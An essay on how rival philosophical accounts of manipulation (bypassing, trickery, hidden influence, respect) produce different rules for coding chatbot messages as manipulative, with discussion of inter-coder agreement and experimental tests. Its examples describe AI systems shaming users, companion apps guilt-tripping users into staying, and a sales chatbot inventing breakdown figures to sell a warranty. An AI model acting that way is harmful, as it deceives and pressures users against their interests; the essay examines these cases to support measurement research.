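# How rival accounts of manipulation lead to different coding rules

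## From a definition of manipulation to a label on a message

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, feel or choose that most writers distinguish from both honest argument and force. Researchers now try to measure it in AI systems. They collect a chatbot's messages, and a coder, who may be a person or another language model, decides which are manipulative. The manipulation rate is the share of messages labeled manipulative.

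Coders who define manipulation differently can label the same message differently. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and then writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A coder who defines manipulation as getting people to feel things their situation does not warrant would label the message manipulative, because a heavy dinner is no cause for shame. A coder who defines it as influence that people do not notice would label the message not manipulative, because the user can hardly miss the reproach. Neither coder has misread the message, and philosophers have defended both definitions. If the assistant sends such a message in a tenth of its conversations, and the coders agree about all the others, the manipulation rates they report for the same transcripts will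 differ by ten percentage points.

### The steps from concept to rate

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI systems should borrow the procedure social scientists use to measure contested ideas such as ideology or democracy. For manipulation, the procedure starts with the loose concept, which is everything people have in mind when they use the word. The researcher narrows this to an explicit definition, then names observable signs of manipulation under that definition and states how the signs combine. The researcher uses these to write a coding rule, which tells coders when to apply the label. Coders apply the rule to a sample of messages, and the rate is the number of messages labeled as manipulation divided by the sample size.

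Evaluators of AI systems often go straight from a loosely defined concept to labelling. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, whose makers gave only a general definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own understandings, which could conflict, for instance over whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. The same problem can arise in labelling manipulation, since people also disagree about whether a true statement can be manipulative.

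A researcher can start from a good definition of manipulation and still choose bad signs of it. One who uses emotional language as the sign will count condolences along with guilt trips. Some researchers label a message manipulative if it shows any one of several signs, hoping to miss nothing, but Klenk points out that this rule can produce the false positives of every sign on the list.

The next step is to write the guidelines for coders. Wallach and colleagues say that, at a minimum, the guidelines should define each sign and give examples and counterexamples, and that the researchers should train the coders and run pilot studies to find ambiguities. A rule can match its definition exactly and still be unusable. The rule "Label the message manipulative if the user could not easily have noticed the influence" is clearly worded, but a coder with only a transcript has to guess what the user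 noticed.

The manipulation rate calculated from the labels depends on which messages the researchers collected. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions (2025)* used 1,200 chatbot replies, 200 from each platform, all responding to a goodbye from a user played by a language model. The rate in that sample may be far from the rate in ordinary companion chat. It could plausibly also change with the model that plays the user. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports an experiment on customer-service tasks in which the success rate of AI agents moved by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Even an accurate manipulation rate does not measure efficacy, which is how far the messages change what people believe or do.

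### Two questions and four accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle wrote and revised in March 2026, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. A coder needs to answer only the first question. In Noggle's test case, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most people would call this justified, but it is still manipulation. A coder who withholds the label because the cause was good has judged whether the influence was justified instead of whether it was manipulative. A rule that defines manipulation as "wrongful influence" creates the same problem, because the coder must decide whether a message is wrong before labelling it. The label can then no longer serve as evidence that the message is wrong.

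Four accounts of manipulation, meaning theories of what makes an influence manipulative, supply most of the candidate rules.

According to the bypassing account, manipulation goes around or impairs the reasoning of the target, the person someone is trying to influence. The standard example is subliminal advertising, imagined as far more effective than it is.

The trickery account defines manipulation as any attempt to get the target to adopt a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention, so lying is one form of it. The coder who objected to unwarranted shame was using this account.

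On the hidden-influence account, manipulation is influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. Noggle classifies this as a bypassing account, but a coder has reason to code the two separately, because whether a person notices an influence is a separate question from whether they reason well about it.

According to the respect account, an influencer manipulates a target by treating them as something to be operated rather than as an agent who responds to reasons. Philosophers have mostly proposed this idea to explain why manipulation is wrong, so a researcher who sorts messages with it is using it for an additional purpose.

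Noggle is a party to this dispute, having defended versions of the trickery account since 1996. In 2020, as Klenk notes, he revised it into the view that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and he defended that view again in a 2025 book. His entry reports objections to that view but uses his own grouping of theories. The grouping includes a family of theories that treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, as in nagging or emotional blackmail. Most writers who describe such pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation.

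Manipulation is usually placed between rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons, and coercion, which works by threats too heavy for anyone to be expected to resist. Labelling everything in between as manipulation would avoid the need for a fuller account, but it would also capture ordinary politeness. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview. People do these things to influence someone without offering reasons or making threats, and hardly anybody would call it manipulation. The chatbot equivalents are a warm greeting or a "good question", so a rate built on this rule would largely count politeness. Cohen adds that "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark depending on its delivery, and delivery is not an argument. If every ingredient of speech other than argument counted as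 manipulation, all language would be manipulation. A more practical objection, which Jongepier and Klenk (2022) raise in *Online manipulation*, is that a definition by exclusion is only as clear as the things it excludes, and neither persuasion nor coercion is well understood.

### What a coder has to know

The accounts differ in how much a coder must find out to label a message. Some of that information is in the text, but the coder may also need to know the facts of the matter, the influencer's aim or the target's state of mind.

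Coders need facts most under the trickery account. To tell whether a frightening claim about a drug produces a faulty belief, they must know about the drug, and to tell whether shame is fitting, they must know what the user ordered and why. Some philosophers hold that the belief or emotion must really be faulty, while others hold that the influencer must regard it as faulty. On the second view, the coder also needs to know the influencer's opinion.

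Whether influence is hidden depends on the target. The same framing of a price may be invisible to one customer and obvious to another who works in sales. Under the bypassing account, the coder must also consider the target's mind, and judge whether the person was able to weigh the matter.

Two messages can have identical wording but need different labels because the speakers' aims differ. Jongepier and Klenk retell an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin: a politician who cares nothing about the environment learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office. Gorin counts this as manipulation, but a sincere candidate could give the same speech. Coders can't distinguish the two candidates from the transcript, so a coder who works only from transcripts in effect rejects Gorin's verdict.

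Klenk illustrates the general problem with the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can belong to a manipulative guilt trip or to a perfectly benign conversation. He concludes that manipulative messages have no reliable surface markers, and that a classifier working on text alone would have to account for many contextual factors that are hard to identify. The argument is strongest against labelling sentences one at a time. A coder who has the whole conversation can often check whether there was a promise, whether the other person had a good reason to break it, and whether the speaker kept pressing after hearing that reason. These checks settle many cases, but not the politician's.

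Aim is even harder to judge with a language model, because people disagree about whether such a system has intentions at all. One response is to drop the requirement of intention, and another is to keep it and say that machines only do something resembling manipulation. The problem also arises with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes Kate Manne's example of a woman who gives extravagant presents to neglectful relatives and seems to be making them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Coders of human conversation already infer aims from indirect evidence, and several substitutes for intention are available for a model.

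The model's instructions are the most direct evidence of intent. *The Hidden Puppet Master (2026)* gave the model a hidden incentive in some conditions but not others, so the researchers knew the purpose of each conversation. Ratings of how far the model pursued a hidden incentive averaged 4.54 in the four manipulative conditions and 1.42 in the two controls. Outside the laboratory, a coder often cannot see the instructions, and a model may guilt-trip a user without being told to.

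The training objective is a second substitute. Klenk suggests looking at what an influence is for, regardless of what anyone intended. A "watch next video" prompt, for example, is for keeping people watching. If developers trained a system to lengthen conversations, that is some evidence about why it pleads with users to stay. But the same objective applies to every message the system writes, so a coder cannot use it to decide which messages to label. Klenk himself sees a risk that generative AI would count as necessarily manipulative, which would make the label useless.

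Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and a coder who can read it may find a plan to make the user feel guilty. Such a plan is good evidence of manipulation. The written reasoning may leave out part of what produced the reply, so not finding a plan is weaker evidence that the reply isn't manipulative.

Klenk's most practical suggestion is to compare a message with what the system would have written if its aim had been to show the user the relevant reasons. A researcher can approximate this by giving the health assistant the same purchase history and asking it only to inform. If the new reply discusses salt and portion size without shaming the user, this suggests that the shame in the original was there for its effect. The test assumes that someone can say what a reply aimed at giving reasons looks like, and the accounts differ on that too.

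### Agreement between coders

Researchers usually support their labels by having two or more coders work independently and reporting how often they agree. The raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two coders each label 5 of 100 messages manipulative but have only 2 of those messages in common. They still match on 94 of the 100, nearly all of them messages that both passed over. Statistics for inter-coder agreement correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The best known is Cohen's kappa (after Jacob Cohen, not the philosopher above), which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

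$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $P_e$ the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. A value of 0 means that the coders did no better than chance, and a negative value means that they disagreed systematically. In the example chance alone gives 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about 0.37. Had each coder labelled half the messages manipulative and matched on the same 94, it would have been 0.88.

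A low kappa can therefore result from a rare label as well as from careless coding, and in safety evaluations one label often dominates. For that reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories (2026)*, which used language models as coders, reported raw agreement alongside figures corrected for chance. One of these was Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and read the same way, but allows for more than two coders, missing labels and graded scales. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained annotators reached an alpha of 0.61 when they rated manipulation from 1 to 5.

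Whether 0.61 is good enough depends on convention. On a common scale, anything above 0.41 is moderate and anything above 0.61 is substantial. Caban objects that the scale came from behavioural research with human raters and has no special authority in AI evaluation, and proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 where a deployment decision depends on the result. James reports the concern that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks, where disagreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material.

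High agreement between coders can be misleading, because it may come from a shared sense of manipulation that the rule never states. Cohen describes a man who gives a woman good advice about attending a party while privately hoping that she will bring her friend. Cohen judges this manipulative if the man raised the subject knowing that she was interested in him, but not if she simply asked. Nothing in Gorin's definition, the one under test, indicates that it matters who raised the subject. Two coders with similar upbringings might still agree on both versions, but a language model or a coder from elsewhere might disagree with them.

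James stresses that agreement also does not show that coders are measuring the right thing. Two coders using a hidden-influence rule could consistently label the health assistant's reproach as not manipulative, while two using a trickery rule could consistently label it manipulative. The coders within each pair could still agree on every message in the set.

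## Manipulation as bypassing or impairing reason

Much of the bypassing account's appeal comes from contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, which works through a person's reasoning. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) calls the account the dominant view among philosophers and argues that it is false. By reasoning he means the abilities to revise beliefs by the rules of logic, judge options against one's own values, adjust to new information, and act on the result. Philosophers disagree about how an influence must affect those abilities to count as manipulation, and their answers lead to at least five coding rules.

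### The strict rule and the loose rule

On the strictest bypassing account, manipulation produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives subliminal advertising, hypnosis and behavioural conditioning as examples, assuming they work as well as people imagine. The corresponding coding rule would be: "Label the message manipulative if it changes what the target does without involving the target's deliberation." To apply this rule, a coder has to know how the message produced its effect.

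The label will almost never apply in a text conversation, because users have to read and understand a message before it can affect them much, and most then write a reply. The encyclopedia entry lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and making people doubt their own judgement, and concludes that none completely bypasses deliberation. The label would also not apply to a companion app that pleads with a user not to log off, because the user can consider the plea and refuse.

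In one unusual exception, which Gorin borrows from the philosopher Eric Cave, two people are on their way to a play that one of them would rather miss. That person triggers the other's compulsion to check the stove, and they turn back. Someone could do this by text, with "Did you turn the stove off?", but a coder who didn't know about the compulsion would take the message for a reminder. An app could also condition its users by greeting every return visit with a burst of affection. The influence would come from a pattern that builds up over weeks, so coders who label one message at a time would miss it.

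The loosest version of the bypassing account comes from one reading of the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation leaves people's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On this reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers, manipulation brings non-rational influences into deliberation. ("Perverts" could also mean that the influence does damage, a narrower claim.) The resulting coding rule is "Label the message manipulative if it influences the target by any means other than offering reasons." A coder needs little beyond the text to apply it.

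Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a mole has changed colour and asks whether it is worth bothering a doctor. The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry, that must be worrying. Changes like that need checking, so please book an appointment this week." The sympathy and the "please" are not reasons, and both may help get the user to the doctor, so the reply is manipulative under the loose rule. Chatbots routinely write like this, so coders using the rule would largely be counting politeness, as they would if they labelled everything between persuasion and coercion as manipulation. The researcher could restrict the label to messages that influence the user mainly through their non-rational part, but the coder would then have to estimate how much influence each part had.

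### Rules between the two

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Sunstein looks for a middle position. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He says the definition would be far too broad without the word "sufficiently", because it would cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice. The reflection rule based on his definition would be "Label the message manipulative if it engages the target's reflection less than the decision calls for." To apply it, the coder has to know what is at stake in the decision and how much thought the message left room for. The target's opinion does not determine the label, because Sunstein wants an objective standard. He also thinks manipulation comes in degrees, so a scale from 1 to 5, like the one in *The Hidden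 Puppet Master*, suits his definition better than a yes or no.

Coders would struggle to reproduce Sunstein's own verdicts. People tend to react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain, and a message can exploit this by describing a choice in terms of what they stand to lose. Sunstein thinks a government campaign about the money households lose by wasting energy is probably not manipulative, because people can still assess the overall effect. Yet he considers it manipulation when banks used the same device to sell costly overdraft cover, although their customers could presumably assess the overall effect too. The most obvious difference is that the banks were serving themselves, but Sunstein also says that "sufficiently" in his definition refers to the amount of reflection, not to whether the influence is justified. Two careful coders could therefore disagree about the banks' message,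 depending on whether they consider the motive.

Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, objects that some manipulation has nothing to do with a lack of reflection. There is nothing wrong with liking a drink because it tastes good and comes in a pretty bottle, but a manipulator can still feed "bad inputs" to this kind of response. For example, a chatbot might invent a seaside childhood because the user had one. Nobody needs to deliberate before warming to someone with a similar past, so the problem is the false story rather than the user's lack of reflection. Sunstein had already conceded in a footnote that such cases suggest his definition is incomplete, and in his 2025 book *Manipulation* he doubts that any single definition will cover all manipulation.

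The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". This gives the damage rule: "Label the message manipulative if the influencer deliberately uses something other than reasons and the target deliberates worse because of it." The reply about the mole no longer counts as manipulative, since nothing suggests that sympathy made the user deliberate worse. But the coder now has to know the influencer's intention and how the target would have deliberated otherwise.

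Two medical cases from Gorin show that coders need to know what patients value, as well as what doctors say, to apply the damage rule. In one, a doctor does not want to use a scarce treatment on a ninety-year-old patient who wants every available treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90 percent do, and she declines. In the other, a doctor uses the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits the patient's own considered judgement. The damage rule applies to the first doctor and apparently not to the second, though Gorin thinks both manipulate.

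The rule also needs a standard for "worse" deliberation. Gorin imagines a man who stands to inherit from his religious cousin and knows that the cousin would see no point in living if there were no God. The man presents the best arguments for atheism he can find, and the cousin thinks them through carefully and takes his own life. The cousin's deliberation was sound by the standard of his own beliefs. A coder can call it worse only by holding the cousin to reasons he did not accept, so the rule has to specify whether coders may do that.

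Gorin himself argues that manipulation need not damage reasoning at all. Manipulators care whether a reason works, and good reasons often do. He describes someone who plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time and spends the interval earning trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. The liar then has to leave the country and never tells the lie, but Gorin holds that the good advice was still manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2018 he defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it bypasses reason. (Massimo Renzo also denies that manipulation bypasses reason, and argues that it exploits people's ability to respond to reasons.) *Interpersonal Manipulation* requires only that manipulators be negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons, not that they fail deliberately.

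Under the tracking rule, a coder labels a message manipulative if the influencer chose it for its effect and would have sent it whether or not it gave the target a good reason. The coder doesn't need to know how the message affected the target's thinking, but does need to know why the influencer chose it. If the influencer is a language model, a researcher can test this directly. For example, if an assistant recommends a savings account, the researcher can make the account's terms much worse in the assistant's briefing and run the conversation again. If the assistant recommends the account just as warmly, its recommendation does not track reasons.

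One can accept that the two-month plan of the friend with the good advice was manipulative and still doubt that each sound argument in it was. On any given day, the advice was what an honest friend would have given. A researcher using the tracking rule therefore also has to decide whether coders should label individual messages or whole campaigns.

### Four test cases

Gorin argues against the bypassing account with the case of Jones, a US presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at his rallies so that religious conservatives will see him as one of their own. Gorin finds it plausible that Jones manipulates the voters he wins this way. Critics have also pointed to influences that seem innocent: telling people something they accept on trust, prompting them to use a sound rule of thumb, and dressing well for an interview (Cohen's example). The table shows which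 of these four cases a coder would label manipulative under each rule.

| Coding rule | Jones quotes Scripture | Reliable testimony | Useful rule of thumb | Interview suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bypassing rule | No | No | No | No |
| Loose bypassing rule | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection rule | Disputable | No | No | Probably not |
| Damage rule | No | No | No | Only if it misleads |
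| Tracking rule | Yes | No | No | Probably |

Jones relies on the voters' reasoning, because they have to infer from the quotations that he shares their faith, and they treat that as a reason to vote for him. Since they act on an apparent reason, the case doesn't count as manipulation under the strict, loose or damage rule. The reflection rule is harder to apply. The voters may have reflected for weeks, but from a false premise, and Sunstein says that "sufficiently" is meant to suggest that people have been tricked or fooled. The case clearly counts as manipulation only under the tracking rule, and only if the coder knows about Jones's private doubts.

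Klenk argues that testimony is a problem for the bypassing account because people often accept what a credible source tells them without conscious thought. A user who asks a chatbot when the pharmacy closes and reads "six" believes it without deliberating. The strict rule does not apply, because the user still deliberates about when to leave the house. A rule about what the target believes, rather than what the target does, would cover nearly every fact a chatbot supplies.

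Under the loose rule, the answer "six" is manipulative if a reason has to be something the user consciously weighs. A defender could reply that the chatbot's good record is a reason to believe it, even if the user never thinks about that record. This changes "rational" from describing a kind of mental process to describing a response that has good support, and a coder cannot judge support without knowing the facts.

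Klenk notes that relying on name recognition is a rational rule of thumb when recognition correlates with whatever one wants to know. A shopping assistant that writes "This is the brand you've heard of" invites that shortcut. The shortcut could be sound for laptops, if the well-known makers run better repair services, but it is worthless for a painkiller with the same active ingredient as the cheap version. Coders would have to know both markets to label the sentence in each case.

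The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that one day's clothes reveal little about what a person is like the rest of the time. The loose rule therefore applies to the interview suit, and the tracking rule probably does too, since most candidates would wear the suit whether or not it was informative. A suit does show some knowledge of the conventions and some willingness to make an effort. Fluent, confident prose is the chatbot equivalent, because it makes an answer look competent even when the answer has little substance. Interviewers expect suits and can discount them, but it is less clear that users discount fluency.

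If the ordinary judgements about these cases are right, the loose rule gives the wrong answer in all four. The strict rule gives the right answer in three, but only because it rarely applies. The reflection rule does best, but the word "sufficiently" leaves coders free to reach the verdict they would have reached without a rule.

### Emotions that fit

A defender of the loose rule can narrow it by counting some emotional appeals as reasons. Jongepier and Klenk point out that philosophers have long regarded some emotions, such as anger at an injustice, as rational responses to the world. Moral argument often relies on feeling too. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks others to imagine being on the receiving end, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative. Under this wider idea of reason, the chatbot may express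 concern about the mole without being coded as manipulative.

But defenders of a bypassing account cannot accept every emotional appeal, because propaganda that keeps people too frightened to think clearly is exactly what they should condemn. Jongepier and Klenk argue that defenders therefore have to explain which emotional responses are sound. The encyclopedia entry makes the same point. The idea of bypassing reason was supposed to distinguish manipulative appeals to emotion from innocent ones, but it can't be applied until someone has already made that distinction.

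The revised rule would include an instruction such as "Ignore appeals to emotions that fit the situation." Whether worry fits depends on what kind of change the user saw in the mole, and how much worry fits depends on how likely the mole is to be dangerous. Guilt about leaving a companion app fits only if leaving lets somebody down, and coders who disagree about whether software can be let down will disagree about the label. Coders would then be judging whether an emotion is faulty, as they would under the trickery account, rather than whether a message bypassed someone's reasoning.

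Sunstein tries to avoid this question by arguing that, even if emotions are judgements of value, manipulators do little to make people think about the values at stake. On this view, the coder has to decide how much thought a user should give to logging off, which is no easier than deciding whether the guilt is fitting.

### Evidence about the target's thinking

Under the strict rule, the reflection rule and the damage rule, the label depends on what happened in the target's mind, and a transcript contains very little evidence of that. Suppose a user says goodnight, a companion app answers that it will miss them, and the user writes, "ok, five more minutes". The user may have thought it over and decided they would enjoy another five minutes. Or guilt may have made them stop thinking about their plan to sleep. The transcript is the same either way, so coders guess by imagining how they would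 have reacted themselves. Klenk judges bypassing harder to turn into a working test than hidden influence, and this lack of evidence is a large part of the difficulty.

Researchers who run their own experiments can collect better evidence, most simply by asking participants afterwards what they remember of the conversation and what influenced them. If participants' choices shifted but they remember nothing of the message, they probably did not deliberate about it. A fluent explanation is weaker evidence that they did deliberate because, as Sunstein notes, people often don't know where their choices come from.

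Reflection time is hard to interpret because a quick answer may mean that the message cut deliberation short, but people also answer quickly when a question is easy or when they trust the source. It would be better for the experimenter to control the time, by letting half the participants answer the companion's plea at once and making the other half wait ten minutes. If the plea keeps people in the conversation only when they answer immediately, its effect depends on their not reflecting.

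Experimenters can test the damage rule most directly with counter-arguments. After the message, they give some participants a strong objection and others a weak one. People who deliberate well should change their views more in response to the strong objection. If participants do so after a plain version of the message but not after the emotional version, the emotional wording has made their deliberation worse.

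An experimenter could also tell participants how and why the system chose its words, then ask whether they feel used. Sunstein says that the mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterward. Because he requires the feeling to be justified, the answers could not establish whether a message was manipulative, but a message that nobody resents after learning its purpose is unlikely to be.

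All of these methods need participants, so they cannot be applied to a log of old conversations. The delay and counter-argument experiments also give group averages rather than a label for each message. A researcher could still use them to check the coders, by testing several types of message on participants and seeing whether the coders label as manipulative the types that impaired deliberation. This check does not work for the tracking rule, because a message's effect on the target's thinking does not show why the influencer chose it.

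## Manipulation as trickery

The trickery account needs standards for what makes a belief or an emotion faulty. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) pictures people as having psychological levers for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from those settings, or further away if they are already off, as most people's are. The attempt is enough, so a message can be manipulative even if the target sees through it.

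Noggle rejects any list of inherently manipulative tactics, because on his account the same technique can be manipulative in one case and not in another. He calls it therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to help patients want what they already believe they have reason to want. Someone who uses conditioning to instil a desire that the person sees no reason for is manipulating them. This makes coding harder, because a tactic is much easier to spot in a transcript than the direction in which someone is trying to influence another person.

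### More than lying

In Noggle's account, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation, which usually requires the beliefs behind them to be true, and they should make things stand out only as much as those things matter.

Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, violates several of these standards at once. In Noggle's reading, he convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful by dropping hints about her and Cassio, without telling an outright lie. Othello then takes a misplaced handkerchief in Cassio's possession as evidence, although he would normally have thought nothing of it. Iago plays on Othello's jealousy and anger until Othello murders her. The jealousy is faulty because Desdemona has been faithful. A companion app could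 do something similar by asking a user, night after night, "Did she say who she was having lunch with?" A coder who only checked statements against the facts would pass this message because it contains no statement to check.

Leaving things out can be manipulative too. Noggle's example is a charity that collects for a good cause but doesn't mention that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for the people who run it.

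An emotion can also be the wrong one when every belief behind it is true. In another of Noggle's cases, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make their friend Peter angry about it when the occasion calls only for disappointment. Or the emotion may give something too much weight. Hansel and Gretel take turns to choose a restaurant, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks. Gretel already knows what he would like to eat, so he isn't trying to change what she believes. He wants her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should on her turn. Messages that exaggerate a danger or dwell on one striking case can fail in these ways as well. (Claudia Mills has proposed a narrower account, on which manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, but Noggle objects that people who work on desires or emotions may offer no reasons at all.)

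### A list of questions for coders

A researcher could turn the account into four questions:

1. Does the message state or imply something false?
2. Does it encourage an emotion that is out of proportion to the facts?
3. Does it draw attention to what matters less, or away from what matters more?
4. Did the influencer mean it to do so?

The coder labels the message manipulative if the answer to the last question and at least one of the others is yes.

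Suppose a shop's chatbot is selling a £120 warranty that replaces a £400 washing machine if it breaks down within three years. The chatbot writes, "A burst hose can wreck a kitchen floor. Imagine coming home to that." Burst hoses do wreck floors, but the message implies that the warranty would help, and the warranty covers only the machine. Whether the dread is out of proportion depends on how often hoses burst. The message also draws the user's attention to floods, when what matters for this purchase is how often the machines break down. The researcher therefore has to give coders the warranty's terms and the breakdown rate.

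Even with those facts, coders may disagree about the second and third questions. Noggle concedes that there are no settled criteria for which emotion suits a situation or which information is relevant to it, and that reasonable people differ over whether something calls for anger or mere annoyance. A researcher would do well to report inter-coder agreement for each question, because good agreement about false statements could hide poor agreement about emotions in an overall figure.

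### Whose standards count

The list combines two tests that philosophers usually treat as rivals. The first three questions concern whether the belief, emotion or attention really is faulty, and the fourth concerns what the influencer was trying to do. For Noggle, an influencer manipulates someone by trying to move that person away from what the influencer considers ideal for them, even if the influencer is wrong about what is ideal. Hanna argues for judging by what is actually ideal instead.

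*Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) gives good reasons not to use the target's own standards instead. Under those standards, honestly arguing for something the target thought false would count as manipulation, but lying to someone who already believed the lie would not.

The choice between the other two standards, the facts and the influencer's view, can reverse a label. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes, "A third of these machines break down within three years." The true figure is 5 percent. The chatbot took the wrong number from an inaccurate web page and gives it to everyone who asks, including people with nothing to buy. The error makes the warranty seem worth about £133 on average, more than its price, when it is worth about £20. The message is manipulative if judged by the facts but an honest mistake if judged by the influencer's view.

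Now suppose that the chatbot's briefing gives the figure as 5 percent and the chatbot writes "a third" to make the sale, but the briefing is out of date and a third happens to be right. The customer ends up with a true belief and a sensible purchase. A coder who judges the message only by its accuracy would not label it manipulative, but on Noggle's view it is, just as a lie is still a lie if it turns out to be true.

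| The breakdown figure | Judged by the facts | Judged by the influencer's view | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, but the chatbot repeats it sincerely | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| True, but the chatbot takes it to be false | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| False, and the chatbot takes it to be false | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

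Noggle has two arguments for using the influencer's view. It keeps manipulation parallel to lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. It also means that people can tell whether they are manipulating someone, and there is little point in forbidding what people can't tell they are doing. Dunstan adds the case of the scholars who taught that health depends on a balance of four bodily humours. They were wrong, but it would be strange to call them manipulators.

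The argument about what people can tell matters little for a coder, who is judging somebody else. Noggle acknowledges that this is hard. To decide whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that people should examine their own intentions, and that it is seldom fair to blame others for manipulation without knowing them well. A coder working from transcripts is poorly placed to apply this test.

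Hanna describes a cult leader who uses the usual recruiting tactics and sincerely believes that they help recruits to see the truth. By the influencer's standards this isn't manipulation, which many people will find hard to accept. Noggle accepts a similar result, that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating, though what the racist does may be worse. Dunstan replies to Hanna that the tactics themselves reveal the manipulation. In "love bombing", for example, members shower a recruit with exaggerated affection. They may believe the doctrine, but they know that they are overstating how much they care. The reply works as long as they know this, but a new member swept up in the warmth may sincerely feel all the affection they express.

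Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, tries to keep the influencer's view of what is ideal for the target as the standard without accepting whatever the influencer happens to think. Werner argues that it must matter whether that view is valid, and proposes requiring the influencer to identify with the target. If developers write in a companion app's instructions that users are happiest when they chat all evening, a coder could then ask whether the developers ever considered such an evening from the user's point of view.

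Ordinary usage won't settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill thinks people use the word inconsistently on this point. But the factual standard has a serious drawback for AI systems, because language models make many honest errors and a coder who goes by the facts will label the persuasive ones manipulative. The measured manipulation rate would then fall whenever a developer made a model more accurate, even if the model was just as likely to mislead people when that helped a sale.

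To use the influencer's standard, a researcher needs some evidence of what the model "takes to be true", whether or not it has beliefs in the ordinary sense. The researcher can, for example, ask the same model about breakdowns in separate conversations, without the sales instructions and with varied wording. If it answers 5 percent there but tells customers a third, the false figure is not an honest error. If it answers a third everywhere, the error is probably honest, although training the model to sell could also have distorted its answers in neutral conversations. The same check works for emotions, since the researcher can ask how worried the owner of such a machine should be. Recording falsity and insincerity as separate labels would let readers who disagree about the standard each work out their own rate.

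### The target's interests

Barnhill's own definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds a condition about self-interest. Manipulation makes people fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically against their self-interest, or likely to be against it in the circumstances.

If a fitness chatbot falsely tells a user that all her friends have been for a run today, and she goes for a run and feels better for it, Noggle would call this manipulation with a kind motive. Under Barnhill's definition, the label depends on which half of the condition the coder applies, because this falsehood did the user good, but false beliefs about what one's friends are doing are typically not in anyone's interest. A coding rule would have to specify whether coders judge the kind of influence or the single case. If they judge the single case, they would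 also have to decide what is good for the user.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* raises a doubt about the condition itself with the example of a politician who gives voters good arguments that she doesn't care about. The voters may be no worse off, but the case still looks like manipulation to those who share Gorin's judgement.

Another difference matters more for measurement. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt, while Barnhill defines it as an influence that has made somebody fall short of an ideal. If the customer laughs at the chatbot's invented breakdown figure and closes the window, a coder using Noggle's definition can still label the message as manipulation, but a coder using Barnhill's can't, because they need evidence that a message worked before labelling it.

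### Pressure without a trick

When a teenager asks for a new phone forty times in a week, the parents aren't deceived. They know what the teenager wants and that the asking is meant to wear them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts nagging, peer pressure, charm offensives and emotional blackmail as a serious problem for the trickery account, because they seem manipulative but don't seem to produce any faulty belief or feeling. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, himself uses nagging and peer pressure to argue against the narrower view that manipulation always involves deception. A chatbot that responds to every request to cancel a subscription with another "Are you sure?" is doing much the same as the teenager, and a coder could answer no to each of the first three questions on the list.

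The 1996 account counts Hansel's sulking as manipulation, even though it is quite open, because it gives his preference too much weight. Nagging sometimes works the same way, but parents who finally buy the phone may think the phone is just as pointless as they did before the nagging.

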